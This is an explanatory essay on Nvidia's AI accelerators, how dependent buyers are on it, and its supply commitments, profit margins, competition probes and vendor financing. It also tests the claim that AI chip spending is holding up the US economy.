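# Nvidia's role in AI computing and the claim that demand for AI chips supports the economy

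## Nvidia, its customers and the claim about the economy

Nvidia, an American company based in Santa Clara, California, designs the chips on which AI developers train and run most of their models. Its sales in the three months to 25 October 2026 were $115.8 billion, about double those in the same months of 2025. Its customers spend still more on the buildings, power supply and cabling that go around the chips. Since 2025, some economists, investors and politicians have argued that this spending is holding up the US economy, and some of them have said that the economy now depends on Nvidia.

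People use the claim in policy arguments and economic forecasts. If it is true, then slowing AI development, restricting chip sales or letting Nvidia falter could each cause a recession in the country. But the claim combines several statements that need different evidence, and separating them takes some knowledge of what the chips do, who makes them and who pays for them.

### What an AI accelerator does

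An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. A model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. To process text, the computer turns each word or fragment of a word into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one grid of parameters after another. Each number that comes out is a sum of products:

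y₁ = w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + … + w₁ₙxₙ

Here the x's are the input, the w's are one row of the grid, and the next row gives y₂ in the same way. A grid with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes 100 million multiplications, and about as many additions, for a single word fragment. No row depends on the result of another, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can work on many rows at once. The CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, has a modest number of powerful cores, which suit long chains of varied instructions. An accelerator has thousands of simple units that do the same operation simultaneously. Nvidia's accelerators are called GPUs, short for graphics processing units, because the company began with graphics for personal computers, where the same parallel approach lets a chip calculate the colours of many pixels at once.

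Training sets a model's parameters, which start as random numbers. The developer feeds in a batch of text and has the model predict each next word. The computer measures the error, works backward through the grids of parameters to calculate which way each one should move, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of words. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results at every round, so the network between them matters nearly as much as the chips.

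Running a model, which engineers call inference, does not change its parameters. The model produces its answer one word fragment at a time, and the chip reads the parameters again for each fragment. One answer costs very little, but the total cost rises with the number of users and the length of their requests. The limit is often how fast the chip can fetch parameters from memory, so accelerators have expensive high-speed memory mounted next to the processor.

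Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia does not report separate revenue figures for training models and running them. This makes it harder to judge how durable the demand is, because accelerators that answer customers' questions earn money now, while those that train the next model are a bet on future earnings. When Nvidia (2026) reported its August results, its chief executive Jensen Huang said that "compute is revenue". That is a fair description of running models for paying customers, but it is hopeful when applied to training.

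### What Nvidia designs and who makes it

Nvidia now sells whole systems as well as chips. Its newest product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a cabinet that joins 72 GPUs to Nvidia's own CPUs and networking equipment. In its August results, the company also listed network switches and the Groq 3 LPX, a separate accelerator used only for running models. Programmers write code for Nvidia's GPUs using its CUDA software, which is one reason customers find it hard to leave Nvidia.

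Nvidia designs its GPUs, but other companies manufacture them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them mostly in Taiwan, although it has also begun production in Arizona. In late 2025, Nvidia announced that TSMC's plant there had produced its first wafer of Blackwell chips, the generation before Vera Rubin, GamesBeat reported. The memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Other firms, many of them Asian, package the chips and assemble the servers. Nvidia has to book all this capacity far ahead, and its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter. Where the manufacturing happens matters for any claim about US growth, because the national accounts subtract goods made abroad.

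Nvidia still keeps most of the money. It reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so about $75 of every $100 in sales remained after the direct cost of the goods. Net income was $65.3 billion.

### Who buys the chips

The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. They use some of the chips for their own AI products, and most of these companies also rent out computing power to others. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have so far rented most of their computing power.

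Sales to data centres brought Nvidia $107.6 billion in the quarter, 93% of its total revenue and 110% more than a year before. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automatic summary of the company's filing with the US securities regulator, divides these sales into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from a group that Nvidia labels AI clouds, industrial and enterprise. The remaining $8.2 billion of total revenue comes from "edge computing", meaning devices outside data centres, such as personal computers, cars and robots. A machine-written summary may contain errors, but these figures add up exactly to the data centre and total revenue that Nvidia reported.

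Hyperscalers therefore account for about 56% of data centre sales and other customers for 44%. The split was almost the same a quarter earlier, when S&P Global (2026) recorded sales of $48.7 billion and $40.3 billion. Nvidia often stresses the breadth of its market, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that about half of the data centre business came from customers other than hyperscalers (Estrada, 2026), which slightly overstates their share. Still, sales to these customers have nearly tripled in a year. Some of them are specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which Nvidia helps to finance.

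Hyperscalers pay for chips out of capital expenditure, the money a company spends on lasting assets such as buildings and servers. The best current figure for the big four is $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, which Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated at the end of October by adding up the companies' forecasts to investors. They spent over $210 billion of it in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

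| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports the same numbers for Amazon and Microsoft. *Trillion dollar man* (Coggan, 2026) puts the same four companies' investment in 2026 at $1 trillion, well above what they have forecast. That figure is right for a different measure. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) finds that six listed companies, the four plus Oracle and SpaceX, were investing at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter.

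The companies' own forecasts also need careful reading. Amazon attributed the increase in its forecast to higher memory prices, so part of the rise reflects price rather than extra machines. Microsoft cut its forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion in July without changing its plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Platformonomics, 2026) explains that Microsoft had lengthened the assumed life of its data centres, which moved some leases out of capital expenditure under accounting rules. Meta owns only a fifth of two large data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas and will lease them once they open.

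Capital expenditure also covers more than chips. Microsoft said in July that roughly two thirds of its spending went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs. Alphabet spent 65% of its third-quarter technical infrastructure investment on servers and networking equipment and the rest on data centres. Nvidia's $60.1 billion of sales to hyperscalers equals a little under 30% of what the big four spent in the third quarter, or about a quarter of what Klein's six companies spent. The periods do not match exactly and Nvidia may define hyperscalers differently, so these shares are only rough estimates, but they suggest that most of the hyperscalers' money does not go to Nvidia.

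The spending has also begun to exceed the cash these businesses generate. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Fitzgerald still thinks combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the AI market.

### Where the claim came from

The best-known version of the claim comes from a note that George Saravelos, a researcher at Deutsche Bank, sent to the bank's clients on 23 September 2025. Edwards (2025), in *The AI boom is unsustainable unless tech spending goes 'parabolic'*, quoted it at length the same day. Saravelos wrote that AI machines "appear to be saving the U.S. economy right now" and that without technology spending the country would be "close to, or in, recession this year". He added that it might not be an exaggeration to say that Nvidia, the key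 supplier of capital goods for the boom, was "currently carrying the weight of U.S. economic growth".

Saravelos meant this as a warning. He said investment would have to stay "parabolic" to go on contributing to growth, which he thought highly unlikely. GDP growth measures change, so a kind of spending adds to growth only while it is rising. If data centre investment goes from $300 billion one year to $600 billion the next, it adds $300 billion to demand (before subtracting imports). If it then stays at $600 billion, it adds nothing, even though spending is still twice its original level. "Parabolic" overstates the requirement, since a steady climb would keep the contribution roughly steady. The slowdown Saravelos expected has not come. A year after his note, the big four were spending 84% more than when he wrote it.

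People repeating the warning soon dropped its second half. Gizmodo repeated the recession line and added that it "checks out", because the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that AI capital expenditure contributed more to US growth that year than all consumer spending. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used the same observation to argue for protecting the boom. Citing another *Journal* report in a post on X, he wrote that AI investment made up half of GDP growth, so a reversal would risk a recession and the country could not afford one.

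Deutsche Bank kept to the gloomier reading. In December 2025, after official figures showed the economy growing at 4.3%, Edwards (2025) reported in *A huge chunk of U.S. GDP growth is being kept alive* the bank's view that the AI spending behind much of that growth came "with no guaranteed return". The newest version of the claim concerns share prices. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 and returned on 23 November. The next day, Coggan called the US market's reliance on him "an extraordinary dependence on one man".

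### The argument, step by step

None of these writers sets out the full argument, but it needs something like the following steps:

1. Investment in AI makes up a large part of US economic growth.
2. Without that investment, growth would be weak.
3. The investment cannot go ahead without accelerators.
4. Accelerators, in practice, mean Nvidia.
5. Therefore the US economy depends on Nvidia.

Economists can check step 1 against the national accounts, but their estimates vary a good deal with what they count as AI investment and how they treat imports. According to Klein, business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and the shells of data centres reached 2.5% of US GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024. That share is small, and the case for step 1 rests on how quickly it has grown, mostly since the end of 2024.

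Step 2 is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe the US economy of 2026 without an AI boom. Without the boom, some of the electricians, loans and power that went to data centres would have gone to other projects, and interest rates might have been lower. A good part of the money was spent on equipment from Asia, and losing that spending would not have reduced US output. Any estimate depends on a model of what would have happened, and people who accept the same accounts can reasonably disagree about the model.

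Step 3 holds up best. Perhaps a quarter of the hyperscalers' spending reaches Nvidia, but accelerators matter more than their share of the cost suggests. An AI data centre cannot do its work without them, and few companies would build one if they could not get the chips to fill it.

Step 4 is weaker. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and now sells systems based on it. Klein's list of the firms that capture most of the spending also includes Broadcom, which helps other companies design custom chips. Nvidia has by far the largest share of the market, but the argument depends on how much a buyer would lose, and for how long, if Nvidia stopped selling to it.

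Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is ambiguous. The economy could suffer because Nvidia cannot deliver chips, say after an earthquake in Taiwan, or because its customers stop ordering them, say after deciding that AI will not be profitable. Steps 3 and 4 apply only to the first case. In the second, Nvidia would be harmed by the fall in orders rather than causing it, and an equally good second supplier would make no difference. Saravelos was worried about orders, so the sentence about Nvidia carrying the weight of growth is about the hyperscalers' budgets, of which Nvidia is the most visible recipient.

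### What "supports the economy" can mean

The phrase has at least four meanings in this debate, and most of the confusion comes from moving between them without notice.

The claim that AI spending supports the economy can mean that this spending accounted for a certain number of percentage points of last year's growth. The *Journal*'s comparison with consumer spending is of this type. It does not directly show what would have happened without AI investment, which is the subject of a counterfactual claim such as Saravelos's "in the absence of tech-related spending". Gizmodo treated the first kind of claim as confirmation of the second, and so did Sacks when he went from half of GDP growth to the risk of recession. A large share of growth is some reason to expect a large loss without the spending, and a sudden stop would probably do more damage than the accounts suggest if it frightened lenders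 and investors. But the share alone is equally consistent with a small loss, if other spending would have filled most of the gap.

A third meaning concerns share prices. On the day of Saravelos's note, his colleague Jim Reid noted that the S&P 500 index of large US companies had risen 13.81% that year, but only 7.65% if every company counted equally. Reid put the difference down to seven big technology firms. Torsten Sløk of the investment firm Apollo warned at the same time that investors were far too exposed to AI. Both were describing the ownership and value of shares, and GDP does not include gains on shares. When Huang came back, Nvidia's market value jumped by nearly $1 trillion, although no extra servers had been installed. Share prices can still affect output, since richer households spend more and companies with high valuations raise money easily, but the rise in the S&P 500 does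 not show how large that effect is.

Finally, the phrase can refer to productivity, meaning more output from the same work and equipment. In a note of 23 September, economists at Goldman Sachs expected AI to raise GDP by about 0.4% over the next few years and by 1.5% in the long run. Those gains would come from people using AI in their jobs, whichever company made the chips, and they could arrive in full after a construction boom had ended. Construction can also raise GDP without making AI's users more productive. Saravelos noted that the growth of 2025 came from building the capacity for AI and not from AI itself, and a data centre adds to GDP in the year it is built even if its owner never recovers the money. The consultancy Bain & Co. gave a reason to worry that owners won't recover it when it estimated, the same day, that paying for the computing power needed by 2030 would take $2 trillion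 of revenue a year and that the world would fall $800 billion short.

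## What depending on one chip supplier means

The claim that the US economy depends on Nvidia, and not just on data centre construction in general, implies that Nvidia's customers could not easily manage without it. Nvidia's market share alone is weak evidence for this, because how widely a product is used doesn't determine how quickly its buyers could replace it.

### Share, power, lock-in and dependence

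Market share is one firm's fraction of a market's sales, measured in money or units. Netscape had most of the web browser market in the mid-1990s, but users could leave by installing another program, and most did within about five years.

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price well above the cost of making one more unit without losing so many customers that the high price becomes unprofitable. It often comes with a large market share, but IBM has it without one. IBM's mainframes are a tiny fraction of the world's servers, yet the banks that own them still pay IBM's prices because decades of their software run on nothing else. This is lock-in, the cost of changing supplier when software, skills and equipment are fitted to the present one. A firm can also have market power without lock-in. For example, a drug company with a patent on the only treatment for a disease can charge a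 high price even if patients would switch to a second drug as soon as one became available.

Supplier dependence is how much a buyer would lose, and for how long, if one supplier stopped selling to it. In February 1997 a fire destroyed the Aisin Seiki factory that made almost all of Toyota's brake valves. Toyota kept very few in stock and had to stop most of its Japanese assembly lines. Other suppliers worked out how to make the valves in their own workshops, and Toyota's production was close to normal again in about a week. Toyota depended on Aisin almost completely over three days but only slightly over a month, so a claim about dependence means little without a length of time. Aisin still had little power over its prices, because Toyota was its main customer and a large shareholder.

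### Nvidia's share in money and in computing capacity

*The AI Weekly* (2026), a February newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market at over 80%. MUFG does not define the measure, but estimates that high are usually based on the value of sales. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, measures share by computing capacity. Its January data summary, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), puts Nvidia at a little over 60%, with Google's and Amazon's chips making up most of the rest.

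Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It divides the number of simple 8-bit calculations a chip can do each second by the H100's number, then multiplies by the quantity sold, according to its *AI Chip Sales*. Google's seventh-generation TPU does about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents in May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These are estimates, and most could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in its Amazon ones. The conversion also uses each chip's rated peak speed. If rival chips reach a smaller part of their rated speed than Nvidia's do because their software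 is less mature, Nvidia's effective share is higher than 60%.

The two shares can both be right, because they differ by price. Suppose Nvidia has 60% of the capacity and charges k times as much per unit of computing as the average for everyone else. Then its share of the money is

60k ÷ (60k + 40)

which is 60% if k is 1, 75% if k is 2, and 80% if k is about 2.7. A value around 2 is easy to explain. At Nvidia's margin, a chip that costs $25 to make sells for about $100. Google pays partners such as Broadcom to turn its own designs into products. If the partner keeps half of what Google pays, a chip with the same production cost comes to $50. Epoch values Google's chips at this lower price, so the profit that Nvidia earns on design never shows up as revenue when Google does the designing for itself. Google began selling TPUs to outside customers in 2026, and Epoch plans to adjust its prices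 to match. That will lower Nvidia's share of the money a little even if nobody changes chips.

The capacity figure is the better guide to dependence because it measures how much computing buyers would have to find elsewhere. The buyers are concentrated too. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. With so few large customers, Nvidia has to treat them with some care, particularly because two of them make competing chips.

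### Why customers find it hard to leave

Nvidia released its CUDA programming tools in 2007, but most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They use a free framework such as PyTorch, which runs each operation using routines that engineers have tuned for particular chips. A fast routine for multiplying two grids of numbers cuts them into blocks that just fit in the chip's fastest memory and orders the work to keep most of the arithmetic units busy. The block sizes and order that work best on an Nvidia GPU may work poorly on a TPU.

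A PyTorch model will therefore often run on a rival's chip with few changes, but it may run slowly. Engineers then have to rewrite the routines that take the most time, trace small numerical differences that can spoil a long training run, and work out again how to spread the model over thousands of chips. They also have to learn tools that fewer people know. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts citations of chips in research papers, gives some idea of the gap. It records 15,327 citations for Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, 9,823 for its successors, the H100 and H200, and 264 for Groq's chip, the most cited from any start-up.

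The biggest buyers of AI chips are the most able to leave CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Suppose switching takes 200 engineers one year and costs $200 million. If the alternative chips are 2% cheaper, a lab that spends $10 billion a year on chips would recover that cost within a year, while a company that spends $20 million would save only $400,000 a year. Universities, ordinary businesses and the smaller cloud companies that rent chips to them therefore depend most on CUDA, since those cloud companies have to stock chips their customers can already use.

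The links between chips are a more physical obstacle. When a grid of parameters is too large for one GPU, several GPUs each take a slice and must combine their partial sums before the next step. Inside a Vera Rubin cabinet, 72 GPUs do this over Nvidia's NVLink connection, which carries more than ten times as much data per second as the network between cabinets. A rival's accelerator cannot simply replace one of the 72 GPUs. Nvidia has begun to license the connection under the name NVLink Fusion. In its November results, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), it announced work with the Taiwanese firm MediaTek to connect other companies' custom chips to its cabinets. A customer could then replace Nvidia's GPUs while still buying its links and switches. AMD and several hyperscalers back an open standard, UALink, that would remove the need for either.

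Because Nvidia sells whole cabinets, a customer's dependence on it can extend to the building. Blackwood observes that cloud operators now have to weigh networking, memory, power and cooling as well as the speed of the GPU, and that an installation is worth its price only if all of these work together. An owner who has laid out power lines and liquid cooling for one supplier's cabinets will have to pay to change them. Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt of data centre capacity has also risen, from roughly $18 billion with the Hopper generation of 2022 to $25 billion with Grace Blackwell and about $40 billion with Vera Rubin, according to an August analysis on SiliconANGLE. Part of the increase pays for more computing from the same electricity, so where power is limited, a cheaper chip that does less work per watt may not be better value.

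### Supply reserved in advance

A customer willing to rewrite its software and redesign its buildings to switch to other chips still needs someone to make them, and Nvidia has booked a large part of the production capacity. NVIDIA's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026) lists $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments at the end of July. Of this, $92 billion fell in the remaining half of fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and $12 billion later. Secwatch.observer's summary and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, both give the November figure as $390 billion.

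The $111 billion rise understates Nvidia's new orders, because the company also took deliveries under old ones. If it used up half of the $92 billion during the quarter, it signed about $157 billion of new commitments in those three months. The goods it sold that quarter cost about $29 billion, so the total equals more than three years of purchases at that rate, though it would cover less time if sales keep growing quickly. Kress, the finance chief, told investors in November that the agreements now run to the end of the decade.

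Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes how Nvidia has reserved capacity at nearly every stage of production through 2028. The reservations cover the small boards that chips sit on, the packaging that joins processor to memory, optical connections and testing. Some of this capacity would not otherwise exist. Nvidia announced in November that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of those boards, would expand its capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level, with production starting in the second half of 2027. New lines like these take little capacity away from AMD or Google, but reservations on existing lines do, and those reservations are the ones that matter to a buyer who wants to switch from Nvidia next year.

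Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, argues that Nvidia's advantage has always come from the systems, software and supply chain around its chips, not the chips themselves. That fits the evidence here, but these advantages will not all last equally long. Software habits built up over nearly twenty years will fade slowly, while supply reservations expire on a date set in the contract, and Nvidia then has to outbid its rivals again.

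### The alternatives in 2026

Five groups of chips compete with Nvidia's for the work of large models.

| Chips | How a lab gets them | Leading labs that use them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's TPUs | Google's cloud and, since 2026, direct sales | Google trains its Gemini models on them; Anthropic also trains on them |
| Amazon's Trainium | Amazon's cloud | Anthropic, for training and for running models |
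| AMD's Instinct GPUs | Open sale and several clouds | OpenAI, which agreed in October 2025 to take up to 6 gigawatts |
| Custom chips designed with Broadcom | Only by commissioning them, which takes years | OpenAI, which ordered 10 gigawatts in October 2025; Google's TPUs also come from such a partnership |
| Huawei's Ascend and other Chinese chips | Mainly within China | Chinese developers such as iFlytek |

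Google is the clearest proof that a lab can train leading models without Nvidia. Anthropic is nearly as good an example, since it made Amazon its primary training partner and has signed for up to a million of Google's TPUs. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it also used Nvidia's GPUs, so the blog climateerinvest (2025) was wrong to report from Nvidia's results call, after the two companies announced a partnership that November, that Anthropic was adopting Nvidia's architecture "for the first time". Still, Anthropic had become one of the leading developers with most of its effort on other chips.

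Anthropic has since been buying more from Nvidia. According to the November results, it has gained more Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin capacity through cloud providers, and the two companies are working together on future designs. A lab that can use three kinds of chip still wants Nvidia's when all three are scarce. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division depend more on Nvidia, since they have trained their main models on its GPUs. OpenAI's contracts with AMD and Broadcom will reduce its dependence as the machines arrive.

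These rivals offer less protection than the table implies because Google, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom all rely on TSMC to make their chips, as Nvidia does. Huawei is the main exception, because US rules bar TSMC from making its chips.

### If Nvidia stopped selling

Nvidia has no reason to cut off a leading lab, but imagining that it did so tomorrow is a good way to measure how much a lab that has trained only on Nvidia's chips depends on the company.

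After a month, the lab would notice little. The chips it already uses would keep working, and most of them belong to cloud companies that earn money from their contracts with the lab. Nvidia could refuse to sell the lab anything new, but it would have to persuade Microsoft or Oracle to refuse as well. The lab could also pay to use other people's GPUs, since the leading labs use only a minority of the world's AI computing. It would start moving its software to TPUs or AMD chips, beginning with the models that answer customers' questions, because running a finished model requires fewer specialised routines than training a new one.

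Suppose the clouds did comply, and the lab could get no new Nvidia capacity from anyone. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3 times a year, so a lab that added nothing would end the first year with 30% of what it needed to keep its share. Say it uses 5% of the world's capacity today. To keep that share, it would need about an eighth of all the chips that Nvidia's rivals deliver that year, and the rivals have already promised most of those to others. If it paid enough to get half of what it wanted, it would finish the year with about two thirds of the computing it had planned. At the industry's pace, that is a delay of a little over four months, plus the time its engineers lose moving software to other chips instead of improving models. Labs release new models every few months, so the delay would hurt a great deal, and some customers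 would leave.

After three years the lab would probably have recovered. Land, power and buildings take two to three years to arrange, so it could plan new sites around other chips from the start. It could also have its own chip by then. OpenAI and Broadcom had been working on theirs for about 18 months when they announced it in October 2025, with the first machines due a year later. The lab's lasting losses would be in market position and money, and they could be large. The effects would be milder for Anthropic and very small for Google's own models. Google's cloud business, however, would lose customers who want to rent Nvidia's chips.

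If Nvidia stopped selling to everyone, existing machines would keep running, but rents for GPUs would jump within days. If the world's present capacity is 100, with 60 from Nvidia and 40 from others, the current trend would take it to 330 in a year. If Nvidia sold nothing more and its rivals kept up their own pace, it would reach 60 + 40 × 3.3, or 192, almost twice what exists today. After three years the industry would have a little over 40% of the capacity it would have had with Nvidia, which at a doubling time of seven months puts it about nine months behind. Three more years of growth at this rate are far from certain, however. If the world's capacity only doubled each year, the industry would have about 47% of what it would have had with Nvidia, and would be about 13 months behind.

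The rivals might do better than that, because AMD and Broadcom could use the capacity at TSMC and the memory factories that Nvidia's orders now fill. Turning a wafer order into working machines would still take many months. The rivals might also do worse, because thousands of smaller customers without engineers to spare would all need help with new software at once, and none of the rivals has ever supported so many. So the industry's dependence on Nvidia looks severe over one year and moderate over three, and it is greatest for the customers who buy the least.

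### Nvidia's own suppliers

The same exercise gives a much worse result for TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's newest products use TSMC's 5nm and 3nm processes and its CoWoS packaging method, which sets processor and memory side by side on a shared base. If TSMC stopped, Nvidia could sell its stock of finished goods for some months, but then it would have almost nothing to sell, and neither would Google, Amazon or AMD. Samsung and Intel run the only other comparable factories outside China, and moving a design to either means redoing much of the engineering. The earlier figure of 40 out of every 100 units coming from elsewhere does not apply here, and more competition between chip designers would not change that.

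In 2026 memory became the tighter constraint. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (정, 2026), a report from the South Korean news agency Yonhap, attributes most of Nvidia's $279 billion of supply commitments to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. These contracts reflect mutual dependence, since Nvidia cannot ship without the memory and the memory makers have built their plans around Nvidia's orders.

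Nvidia's commitments to suppliers also expose it to cuts in its customers' spending. Hyperscalers can trim next year's budget at short notice, whereas Nvidia has promised to pay its suppliers for years ahead. Nvidia's total commitments, including those outside the supply chain, had reached $540 billion in November, according to Shilov. If orders fell sharply, Nvidia would have to renegotiate or pay for parts it could not sell, and part of the shock would fall on Taiwan and South Korea.

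### Does a 75% margin show monopoly power or scarcity?

Nvidia spends part of its gross margin on research, but its operating profit, what remains after research and other running costs, was still 67% of sales in the quarter to October.

Textbooks relate a firm's margin to its customers' choices. A firm that can set its own price does best when

(price − cost of one more unit) ÷ price = 1 ÷ e

where e is the percentage of unit sales it would lose by raising its price 1%. Nvidia's 74.8% gives an e of about 1.3. A firm with close substitutes would lose far more than that, so on this reading Nvidia has a great deal of market power.

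The formula assumes, however, that the firm can make another unit at roughly the same cost. When factories are full, the price rises until demand matches supply, and even an industry with many sellers can earn huge margins. Hotels in a small town can charge triple during a festival, for example, though none of them is a monopoly. Buyers are short of AI chips, so some of Nvidia's margin could come from the shortage rather than from a lack of competition.

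Scarcity alone should send most of the profit to TSMC and the memory makers, because they own the bottleneck and Nvidia does not. The memory makers are taking more of it. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter, which raises the cost behind each $100 of sales from about $25 to about $28.50. Shilov reports that rising costs have also led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. If customers accept higher prices then, that will be good evidence of Nvidia's power over them.

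AMD buys from the same factories in the same shortage, but its gross margin in late 2025 was in the mid-50s, about 20 points below Nvidia's. The comparison is rough because AMD's figure covers its whole business, including processors for personal computers, but a gap that large is hard to explain by scarcity alone. Nvidia's margin also rose by 1.4 points over a year in which its sales doubled. A margin that came only from shortage should shrink as supply grows, unless demand grows faster, which may have happened here.

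Nvidia is paying suppliers to expand as fast as they can, whereas a textbook monopolist would hold back output to keep prices high. Most likely, Nvidia earns most of its margin from better products and lock-in, and the shortage lets it charge the full value of both because customers have no alternative this year. If Nvidia still made a 70% margin in a glut, when buyers could get any chip they wanted, scarcity could be ruled out as an explanation.

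### Competition cases

Competition law in the United States and Europe does not forbid a large market share or a high profit margin. Authorities have to show that a firm shut rivals out by means other than a better product, and they have achieved little against Nvidia. Their clearest success came before the AI boom, when the US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, the British company whose chip designs are used in most smartphones. Nvidia dropped the purchase two months later.

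French officials searched Nvidia's offices in September 2023, and the French competition authority warned in 2024 about the AI industry's reliance on Nvidia's CUDA software. In the United States, news organisations reported in 2024 that the Justice Department was looking into complaints that Nvidia penalised customers who also bought from its rivals. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit. China's case concerns Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, the Israeli maker of the networking equipment that connects Nvidia's cabinets. Chinese regulators had approved the deal on conditions, and in September 2025 they announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the antimonopoly law. They announced it during a trade dispute with Washington, so competition may not have been the only motive. None of these inquiries had led to a fine or a change in Nvidia's business by the end of 2025.

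Nvidia has meanwhile continued to absorb possible rivals and companies in related businesses. Air Street Press describes its deal with Groq, whose chip appears in more research papers than those of other start-ups, as an acquisition. Formally, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and hired its leaders, but Groq continued to exist as a company. In 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main public library of open AI models. Developers go there for models that run on many makers' chips, so a competition authority would want to know whether that would continue under Nvidia's ownership.

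The complaint about penalties bears most directly on dependence. In a shortage, a seller can punish a customer for buying elsewhere by delivering that customer's chips last, without raising the price, and the customer will have trouble proving why. An investigator would need to see how Nvidia decides who gets chips first, and whether customers who also buy from AMD or design their own chips wait longer than comparable customers who do not.

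## How Nvidia helps pay for demand for its chips

Nvidia supports some of the companies that buy its chips by investing in them or guaranteeing their rent, which complicates the claim that demand for AI chips supports the economy. If Nvidia stopped, orders for its chips would fall, because the weaker customers would struggle to borrow. Part of the US data centre boom may therefore depend on Nvidia's financing, even where a customer could use another firm's chips.

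### Vendor financing, ordinary investment and sham sales

In vendor financing, a seller invests in its customers, lends to them or guarantees their debts. Ford does this when it lends people money to buy its cars. When the money returns to the seller as sales, people call it circular financing, usually as a criticism.

An ordinary investment earns its return from something other than the recipient's purchases from the investor. For example, when Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares, it hoped to gain from products the two companies would develop together, and Intel's orders for Nvidia chips hardly mattered. In a sham sale, the buyer has no real use for the goods. For example, the telecoms companies Qwest and Global Crossing swapped similar amounts of network capacity in 2001, and each reported its sale as revenue.

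Nvidia's deals with AI labs fall between these cases. The chips exist, the labs use them heavily, and the labs have paying customers. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab would have bought as many chips at the same price if the money had come from someone else. US accounting rules address only a narrower problem, by requiring a seller that pays more for a customer's shares than they are worth to subtract the excess from its revenue. A private lab's shares have no market price, so the best evidence of their worth is a funding round in which Nvidia may be one of the largest investors.

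### One deal followed through the accounts

Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI lab. The lab signs a contract to rent computing capacity from a cloud company for $9 billion a year over five years. The cloud company borrows $24 billion against this contract, to be repaid in equal parts over the five years. It adds $6 billion from its own shareholders, then spends $20 billion on Nvidia's systems and $10 billion on supporting equipment.

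| Party | Income | Assets | Debts and promises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | $20 billion of sales on delivery, about $15 billion of it gross profit | $10 billion of shares in the lab | None, unless it guarantees someone's payments |
| AI lab | Nothing from issuing shares; later, whatever its customers pay | $10 billion in cash | $45 billion of rent, which may appear only in a note to the accounts |
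| Cloud company | $9 billion of rent a year | $30 billion of equipment | $24 billion of loans |
| Lenders | Interest, $1.9 billion in the first year at 8% | $24 billion of loans | Whatever they owe their own investors |

At this point, the lenders have paid for most of the chips, and very little of Nvidia's $10 billion has gone toward them. Nvidia's money made the lab's promise believable because it covers the first 13 months of rent. Nvidia reports its whole profit on the chips when it delivers them, but the rent needed to justify buying them is paid over five years.

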